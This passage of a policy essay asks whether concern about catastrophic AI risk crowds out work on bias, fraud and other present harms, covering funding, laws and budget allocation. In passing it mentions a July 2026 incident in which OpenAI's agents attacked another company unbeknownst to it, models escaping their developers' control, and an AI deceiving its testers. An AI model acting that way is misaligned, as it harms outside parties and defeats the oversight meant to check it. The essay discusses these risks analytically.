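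Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also rarely work together or engage with each other's field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classed 95.4 percent of papers as disengaged from the other field. Safety is therefore probably not drawing many established researchers away from ethics, although the two fields may still compete for students, jobs and grants.

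The evidence on grants is older. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a late-2023 review by Grunewald, who works on AI governance. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. That was roughly four times as much per year as the foundation's 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

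Grunewald also found that Google searches for AI ethics and several of its best-known advocates were higher after the alarm of spring 2023 than before it. In a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, however, searches for copyright and AI ethics fell slightly when interest in existential risk rose. The model assumed that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic.

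This is good evidence only that funding for present harms did not collapse in 2023. Foundations often plan grants months ahead, and a few large awards can hide cuts elsewhere. A funder that increased its support in 2023 could have withdrawn it since, so a proper test would follow the same foundations' budgets to 2026.

### What governments write into law

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, counted the risks that appear in 684 federal documents about AI. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include proposals as well as laws. A document can appear in several rows:

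| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
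| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |

Fraud and privacy each appear in more than four times as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals, so federal policymakers clearly have not abandoned present harms for that scenario. Critics who care most about discrimination have a stronger case, since dangerous capabilities and weapons both appear more often than discrimination does. Jobs and the environment get as little attention as AI pursuing its own goals.

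But Hung and colleagues measure how much officials write, which doesn't show what governments enforce. A bill that never passes counts as much as a law, and the count leaves out state laws and general laws against fraud or discrimination. It also combines all six years, so it can't show whether present harms received a smaller share of attention after 2023. Silva argues that policy has moved towards catastrophic risk and cites 2025 announcements by the governors of California and New York, but a federal count can't test a claim about state policy.

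Individual decisions before 2025 count against the distraction argument. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses, even though it came during the first wave of alarm about extinction. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's lobbying, even though they rarely work together.

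### Who gets invited to advise

The critics' best reply is that displacement happens among a few powerful people, where public surveys and news counts can't detect it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented. Critics writing in Scientific American argue that policy should have a scientific basis, and complain that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or industry-funded academics. A minister who hears mostly from such people could neglect bias and labour conditions even while the public remains as worried about them as ever.

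Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside executives. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because signing a statement doesn't give anyone access to ministers. Records of actual decisions are a better test of the complaint.

At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, by Grunewald's count, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is sensible if they do the work, but attention to catastrophe has displaced it if ministers spend their time on the summit and nobody follows up on those harms.

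AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a model crosses a certain threshold of danger, are stronger evidence for the critics. Silva reports that these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Under most frameworks, then, evidence that a model treats Black users worse doesn't oblige the company to add safeguards, as a dangerous capability can. But to show displacement, critics would also need evidence that companies would have written rules on discrimination if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

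According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. Its committee still thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

The critics are right that some influential agendas prioritise catastrophic risks, but have not shown that this reduces the total work on present harms.

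### The reverse charge

Some people who worry about catastrophe in turn accuse critics who dismiss it of weakening the case for regulating AI at all. Swoboda and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for oversight now, because it shows how much could go wrong. If so, people who ridicule that talk may be discouraging rules that would also protect people from present harms.

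Newsom's veto partly fits this account. He objected that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive, which resembles the critics' argument. But he also worried about burdening California's companies and slowing innovation. He signed the bills on fake content, so regulation of present harms went ahead even though the bill on catastrophe failed. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order, including its provisions on bias and fraud. Neither decision shows that officials dropped such rules because critics had persuaded them that catastrophe was a fantasy, which is the evidence the reverse charge would need.

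Critics who dismiss catastrophe could still lose allies. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* reports that right-leaning outlets in its sample mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning ones. It also reports that right-leaning outlets in the United States often present AI bias as bias against conservatives. A campaign for independent testing of AI models might therefore win more conservative support by mentioning loss of control than by mentioning discrimination alone.

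CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises when people hear about harms closer to them, such as losing their jobs. A campaign that wants broad support could test both kinds of message before choosing one.

### How to find displacement in one's own work

A funder can check for displacement in its own accounts without settling the question for the whole world. It should start by asking where the money for new work on catastrophe came from. Suppose it opens a $20 million safety programme, with $15 million from a donor who would not have given to anything else and $5 million from the general budget. If 60 percent of that budget normally goes to present harms, the programme has displaced about $3 million of spending on them, or 15 cents for each dollar it spends. If all $20 million had come from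 the general budget, it would have displaced $12 million.

Money isn't the only thing that a new priority can displace. A funder or ministry could also keep these records:

| What to record | Possible sign of displacement | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals on present harms that reviewers approve but the funder can't afford | The number rises after the safety programme opens | More people are applying |
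| Advisers and witnesses, by the harms they work on | People who work on present harms get fewer invitations | Another committee now hears from them |
| Time in senior meetings | Fraud or discrimination moves to the end of the agenda, or off it | Officials have already settled the matter |
| Risks covered in policy documents | Present harms get a passing mention where they used to get specific measures | A separate law now covers them |

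A ministry can score the documents on the scale that Hung and colleagues used. A document scores 1 if it doesn't mention a risk, 2 if it gives the risk no more than a few sentences, and 3 if it describes clear measures against it. Scoring each year separately would show the trend, which the federal count doesn't.

A ministry can check its advisers against a wider group. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel of experts to choose the three AI risks that concerned them most, no risk got more than 26.8 percent. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by concentrated power and disinformation. If nearly all of a ministry's advisers name the same danger, the ministry has probably invited too narrow a group.

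To estimate how much work a new unit displaces, the ministry needs to compare its department with a similar one that has no such unit. Suppose one department opens a unit on catastrophic risk, and the hours its staff spend on present harms fall from 10,000 to 9,500 in a year. In a similar department without a unit, the hours rise by 10 percent. If the first department would otherwise have followed the same trend, its staff would have spent 11,000 hours on present harms, so the unit displaced about 1,500 hours.

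The accuracy of that estimate depends on how similar the two departments are. A wave of fraud that kept only the other department busy would make the displacement look larger than it was. The ministry also has to start recording hours before the unit opens to have a baseline.

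## Divide the budget

Records like these show a ministry how much its work on catastrophe takes from the rest of the department, but not how much it should spend on each. That should depend on the marginal return, the good that the next dollar would do, rather than on the size of the problem. Extinction would be far worse than a wave of fraud, but if nobody knows how to use another $1 million to make extinction less likely, that money will do more good against fraud.

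### The next dollar

Marginal returns usually diminish, because a sensible funder pays for the best projects first. Suppose a funder splits $100 million a year into blocks of $20 million and estimates the benefit of each further block:

| Block of $20 million | Spent on present harms | Spent on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| First | $120 million | $200 million |
| Second | $80 million | $90 million |
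| Third | $50 million | $40 million |
| Fourth | $30 million | $20 million |
| Fifth | $20 million | $10 million |

Spending the whole budget on catastrophe would produce $360 million of benefit, and spending it all on present harms would produce $300 million. The funder does better by choosing the five most valuable blocks across both columns (200, 120, 90, 80 and 50), which produce $540 million. It then spends $60 million on present harms and $40 million on catastrophe, even though the most valuable single block is for catastrophe.

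The answer also depends on what other funders already pay for. A problem is neglected if it gets little money and work for its size, which leaves good projects unfunded. This funder should spend $80 million on present harms if others had already funded the first two blocks of work on catastrophe, and $60 million on catastrophe if they had instead funded the first two blocks on present harms.

A mix isn't always best. A donor with $10,000 can't fund all the good projects of either kind, so the whole sum should go to the best project. Some work also achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. For example, a laboratory that needs $80 million to run its first test can't run any tests with $40 million.

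The two camps disagree about which side is neglected. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, thinks the study of long-term risk gets far too much money. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), cites $336 million that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had directed to AI safety research. But ten American philanthropies jointly pledged more than $200 million in 2023 for work on present harms. These totals cover different periods and leave out what companies and governments spend. They also can't show which side has the better unfunded project. To find out, a funder has to read the proposals that it and others have turned down.

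Neglect alone doesn't justify a grant, since people may be ignoring a problem because nobody can do anything about it yet.

### A break-even example

Suppose a country of 100 million people can afford only one of two programmes, each costing $500 million over ten years. Programme A prevents $2 billion in present harms. Programme B lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill half the population.

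At $10 million a life, which is roughly what US agencies use, the catastrophe would be a loss of 50 million × $10 million = $500 trillion. B matches A if it lowers the chance of that loss by

$2 billion / $500 trillion = 0.000004, or 4 in a million.

This is the same as saving 200 lives in expectation. How hard it is to achieve depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

| Chance of the catastrophe in the ten years | Share of the risk that B must remove to match A |
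|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% |
| 1 in a million | Impossible. Removing all of it would do a quarter as much good as A |

If the risk is 1 percent, B only has to bring it down to 0.9996 percent, though someone still has to explain how B would do it. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the danger, $500 million removes 0.5 percent. B is then the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.08 percent. If the funder thinks B has only a one-in-ten chance of working, B has to remove ten times as much when it does work, or 0.4 percent of a 1 percent risk.

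Spending $500 million on B is better than doing nothing if it lowers the chance by at least 1 in a million. If B lowers it by 2 in a million, it passes a cost-benefit test, but officials who assess B alone will miss that A is the better choice because it would do twice as much good with the same money.

They also can't check afterwards whether B worked, since nobody could observe a fall of 4 in a million. The country would have to judge B by intermediate results, such as whether its researchers find faults that other engineers have planted in a model. A's results are much easier to check, which is a good reason to trust its estimate more, but not to treat B's benefit as zero.

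### Measures that serve both aims

Some spending helps against both kinds of harm. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI companies could take. The experts said whether each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors such as energy, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. These measures were among the most widely supported:

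| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work, from the least to the most favourable of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70 to 91% |
| Assessing risks before a model's release | 70 to 86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62 to 87% |
| Outside checks on how a company tests its models | 63 to 83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66 to 75% |
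| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51 to 84% |

Specialists in weapons and specialists in discrimination like many of the same measures, which is encouraging. But the percentages are opinions, and nobody has measured how much harm the measures prevent. The survey optimistically assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Only 7.9 percent of the experts worked in industry, where people know most about the practical difficulties. The experts judged whether the measures would work and were technically feasible, but not whether they were worth the money.

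Incident reporting serves both aims because the same office can receive reports about agents that broke into another company and about a chatbot that leaked medical records, and then warn everyone else. Better security protects customers' data and the weights of a powerful model, which a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards. An outside audit is useful against both kinds of harm only if the auditor looks for both, because testing whether a model helps people make a nerve agent won't show how it treats job applicants.

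Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, works much better against present harms than against catastrophes. A company that expects to compensate fraud victims has a reason to prevent fraud. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a $500 trillion catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it at most 1/500 of the incentive that the full loss would justify. After an extinction, no one would be left to sue. Liability can still make companies more careful about smaller failures that might come first.

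Other measures help with either present harms or worst-case scenarios, but not both. Examples include compensating people whom facial recognition software has misidentified and researching how to control a superintelligence.

A measure that serves both aims is worth funding only if its total benefit exceeds that of the spending it would replace. Suppose $20 million spent on audits would bring $45 million of benefit against present harms and $40 million against catastrophe. The total of $85 million exceeds the benefit of the third block on present harms, so the funder with $100 million should buy the audits and drop that block. If the audits brought only $20 million of each kind of benefit, the funder should leave them out, even if both camps liked them.

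### Whether curing human failings would be enough

Some critics go further and argue that work on ordinary human failings would take care of the catastrophe too. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if people fail in some way, for example through ignorance, recklessness or malice.
2. People can therefore reduce the existential risk by reducing those failings.
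3. They have good reason to do that anyway, since the same failings cause other harms.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Engineers may choose training data carelessly, users may trust a system too much, and regulators may favour one interest over the others. The July 2026 break-in fits the argument well because OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, and better monitoring would have been useful whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

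Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people dealt with familiar failings, but they don't accept the fourth step. People could work on the failings and the extreme scenarios at the same time, and they may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. For example, a company that has never considered how an AI might deceive its testers won't know that its testing is careless.

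They also doubt the first step. Several research groups might each behave sensibly and still publish results that become dangerous only when somebody combines them. A defender could reply that combining them without checking is itself a human failing. But if every possible cause of disaster counts as a failing, the argument shows only that we can prevent disasters by not causing them, which doesn't help a funder decide what to pay for.

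Their last reply is that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and may get only one chance with a superintelligence. The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun supports the first point, because they differ so deeply about the danger that at least one set of leading experts must be badly wrong. The second point is weaker, because it holds only if the takeover is sudden.

The argument from human frailty lowers the value of specialised work on catastrophe, and a funder can estimate by how much. Suppose better training, monitoring and regulation would cut a 1 percent risk by 60 percent, to 0.4 percent. To match Programme A, Programme B would then have to remove 0.1 percent of the remaining risk, rather than 0.04 percent of the original risk. That is harder, but specialised work could still be the better choice.

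### Britain's institute changes its name

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

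The UK government cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's remit, arguing that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, said he was deeply concerned by the change.

With this change, the government drew a line between threats to security and threats to equal treatment, rather than the usual one between present and future harms. The institute kept its work on fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms. It also kept some of its most theoretical work. Loi and colleagues point to its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, which funds research because today's methods of controlling AI may not be good enough for future systems.

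Other British bodies enforce the laws against discrimination, so dropping bias from the institute's work could be a sensible division of labour. But the institute already had engineers and early access to unreleased models, which are the parts of testing that are hardest to obtain, so adding a set of bias tests would probably have taken little extra work. The government could answer that specialists' time is scarce even when access is free, but an equality regulator without the same access can't find a model's faults before its release.

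### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary code, finished in July 2025, sets out how the companies can comply.

Drafters and campaigners argued for months over which risks belonged in the code. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to rights already supported by evidence (CDT, 2024). The third draft, published in March 2025, moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list. A company had to assess these risks further only if they were specific to its model's most advanced capabilities.

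CDT answered in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that discrimination can itself grow with capability. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The drafters had said that other European laws would deal with such problems better, but CDT reviewed those laws and found gaps in each. The strictest rules for online platforms, for example, apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules for high-risk AI systems cover only risks that the system's maker can reasonably reduce, and a firm that builds hiring software on someone else's model usually can't redesign the model.

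CDT also pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups added that companies could refuse to give European developers information about any optional risk they hadn't selected. Several legislators who had negotiated the Act also objected to the optional list.

The final version partly addressed the critics' objections. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, reports that the examples they must consider range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. So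 companies must consider rights again, but a company can still decide that its model poses no such risk, which it can't do with the first four.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the code applies to the companies that provide these models, not to the systems other firms build with them. This makes sense for harms that arise only in use, but is inefficient for a fault in the model itself. Suppose 1,000 firms build on one biased model and each spends $100,000 testing for the same fault, for a total of $100 million. The model's maker could have tested for it once for perhaps $2 million.

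Some companies thought the code asked for too much. Meta refused to sign it, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

### California's thresholds

In September 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill on catastrophic risk, Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. All developers of these models must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The act protects whistleblowers.

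A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or take more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision.

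These thresholds treat one death as equal to about $20 million of property, twice the official value of a life. That is far more reasonable than the Delphi study's top level, which equates a death with $100,000. The thresholds are also low enough to include disasters that are clearly not existential.

The definition doesn't cover criminals who use a model to steal $2 billion through thousands of small frauds, because there is no single incident and people are directing the crime. It also doesn't cover a hiring program that turns away a million qualified applicants. The act ignores smaller models, a gap Newsom complained of in the 2024 bill. Discrimination and deepfakes are left out too, but other California laws deal with them. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected for the opposite reason, warning that rules on how companies develop AI could squeeze out start-ups.

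The act's reporting duty could serve both aims, but the definitions limit it to dangerous events. Extending it to serious cases of fraud or discrimination would cost less than setting up a second reporting office, but it would also bring in many more reports, and officials could miss an urgent one among them.

### Proposals for joint work

People were trying to bring the two camps together well before the letters of 2023. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the split a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies, which could shape what comes later, and that people worried about present harms could learn from the other camp's forecasting and planning.

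Stix and Maas (2021) offered a more detailed plan in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they support the same policy for different reasons and set the reasons aside. It is useful when they have to act now but can't settle the deeper dispute soon. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one example.

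They suggest four areas for such agreements in AI policy: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from hidden manipulation. On manipulation, both camps could support the same privacy law for different reasons. One worries about companies that steer what people buy and believe, while the other fears a regime that uses the same tools to make its values permanent.

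Stix and Maas support their plan with three historical cases. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety standards for genetic engineering. A united group of scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence over policy. These cases are weak evidence, because they differed in many ways besides whether the experts were united.

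Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down as soon as circumstances change. Two camps that both support audits, for example, could disagree about whether a company that fails one should stop training or fix its product and continue. They also acknowledge that people who agree too early may miss a better policy that they would have found by debating longer. An agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI" commits nobody to anything, so Stix and Maas want agreements about specific measures, such as certification with named tests.

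AlgorithmWatch is much less hopeful. Loi and colleagues accept that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but they think real dialogue is impossible as long as longtermists multiply small probabilities by endless future generations. They propose putting rights first by assessing how a system affects people's rights before it is used, investigating harm to particular communities, and strengthening democratic institutions so that they can handle whatever risks arise. They also suggest that rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against an existential threat, though they admit that this claim needs research.

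They are right about a funder that counts future people. Counting 100 trillion future people instead of 8 billion living ones multiplies the value of preventing extinction by 12,500. If the catastrophe in the funder's table is extinction, the value of even the last block of spending on preventing it rises from $10 million to $125 billion. That is more than any work on present harms is worth, so diminishing returns no longer lead to a mix. But a funder that uses the same table and counts only living people spends more on present harms than on catastrophe, so expected value doesn't by itself make one aim override the other.

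Any agreement between people who worry about existential risk and their critics would leave some conflicts unresolved. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) finds that both camps distrust the AI companies and support many of the same rules. They still differ over how likely uncontrollable AI is and whom to help first. People who worry about existential risk tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while their critics tend to give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but it can't settle whom to help first.

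*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recommends separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. In practice, a ministry could have specialists estimate what each programme would achieve and let elected officials decide how much extra weight to give the worst off.

Officials can also set a minimum for work they owe people as a matter of right. In the case where others have already paid for the first two blocks on present harms, the best split is $60 million for catastrophe and $40 million for present harms, with an expected benefit of $410 million. If the government insists on at least $60 million for present harms, the benefit falls to $390 million. Voters can decide whether keeping the commitment is worth losing $20 million of expected benefit.

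### Signs of a bad allocation

A reader can often tell that a budget is badly divided without having a better estimate of p(doom). These signs deserve a question to whoever drew it up:

- The only reason given for a programme is the size of the problem. Nobody has estimated what the money would change.
- The money is split evenly to keep both camps quiet. An even split is right only if the last dollar on each side does about the same good.
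- A large funder puts everything into one aim, although its own figures show that the last grants there would achieve very little.
- Officials say that another body will deal with a harm they have left out, but haven't checked whether it has the money, the legal powers and the access to models to do so.
- A programme claims to serve both aims but reports results for only one.
- The budget favours whatever is easiest to count. Fraud losses are easier to measure than lost privacy or a slightly smaller chance of disaster, but that doesn't make them more important.
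- Nobody can name a finding that would move money from one side to the other next year. If a successful trial of a safety method, or a sharp rise in fraud, would leave the split unchanged, the estimates aren't influencing the decision.
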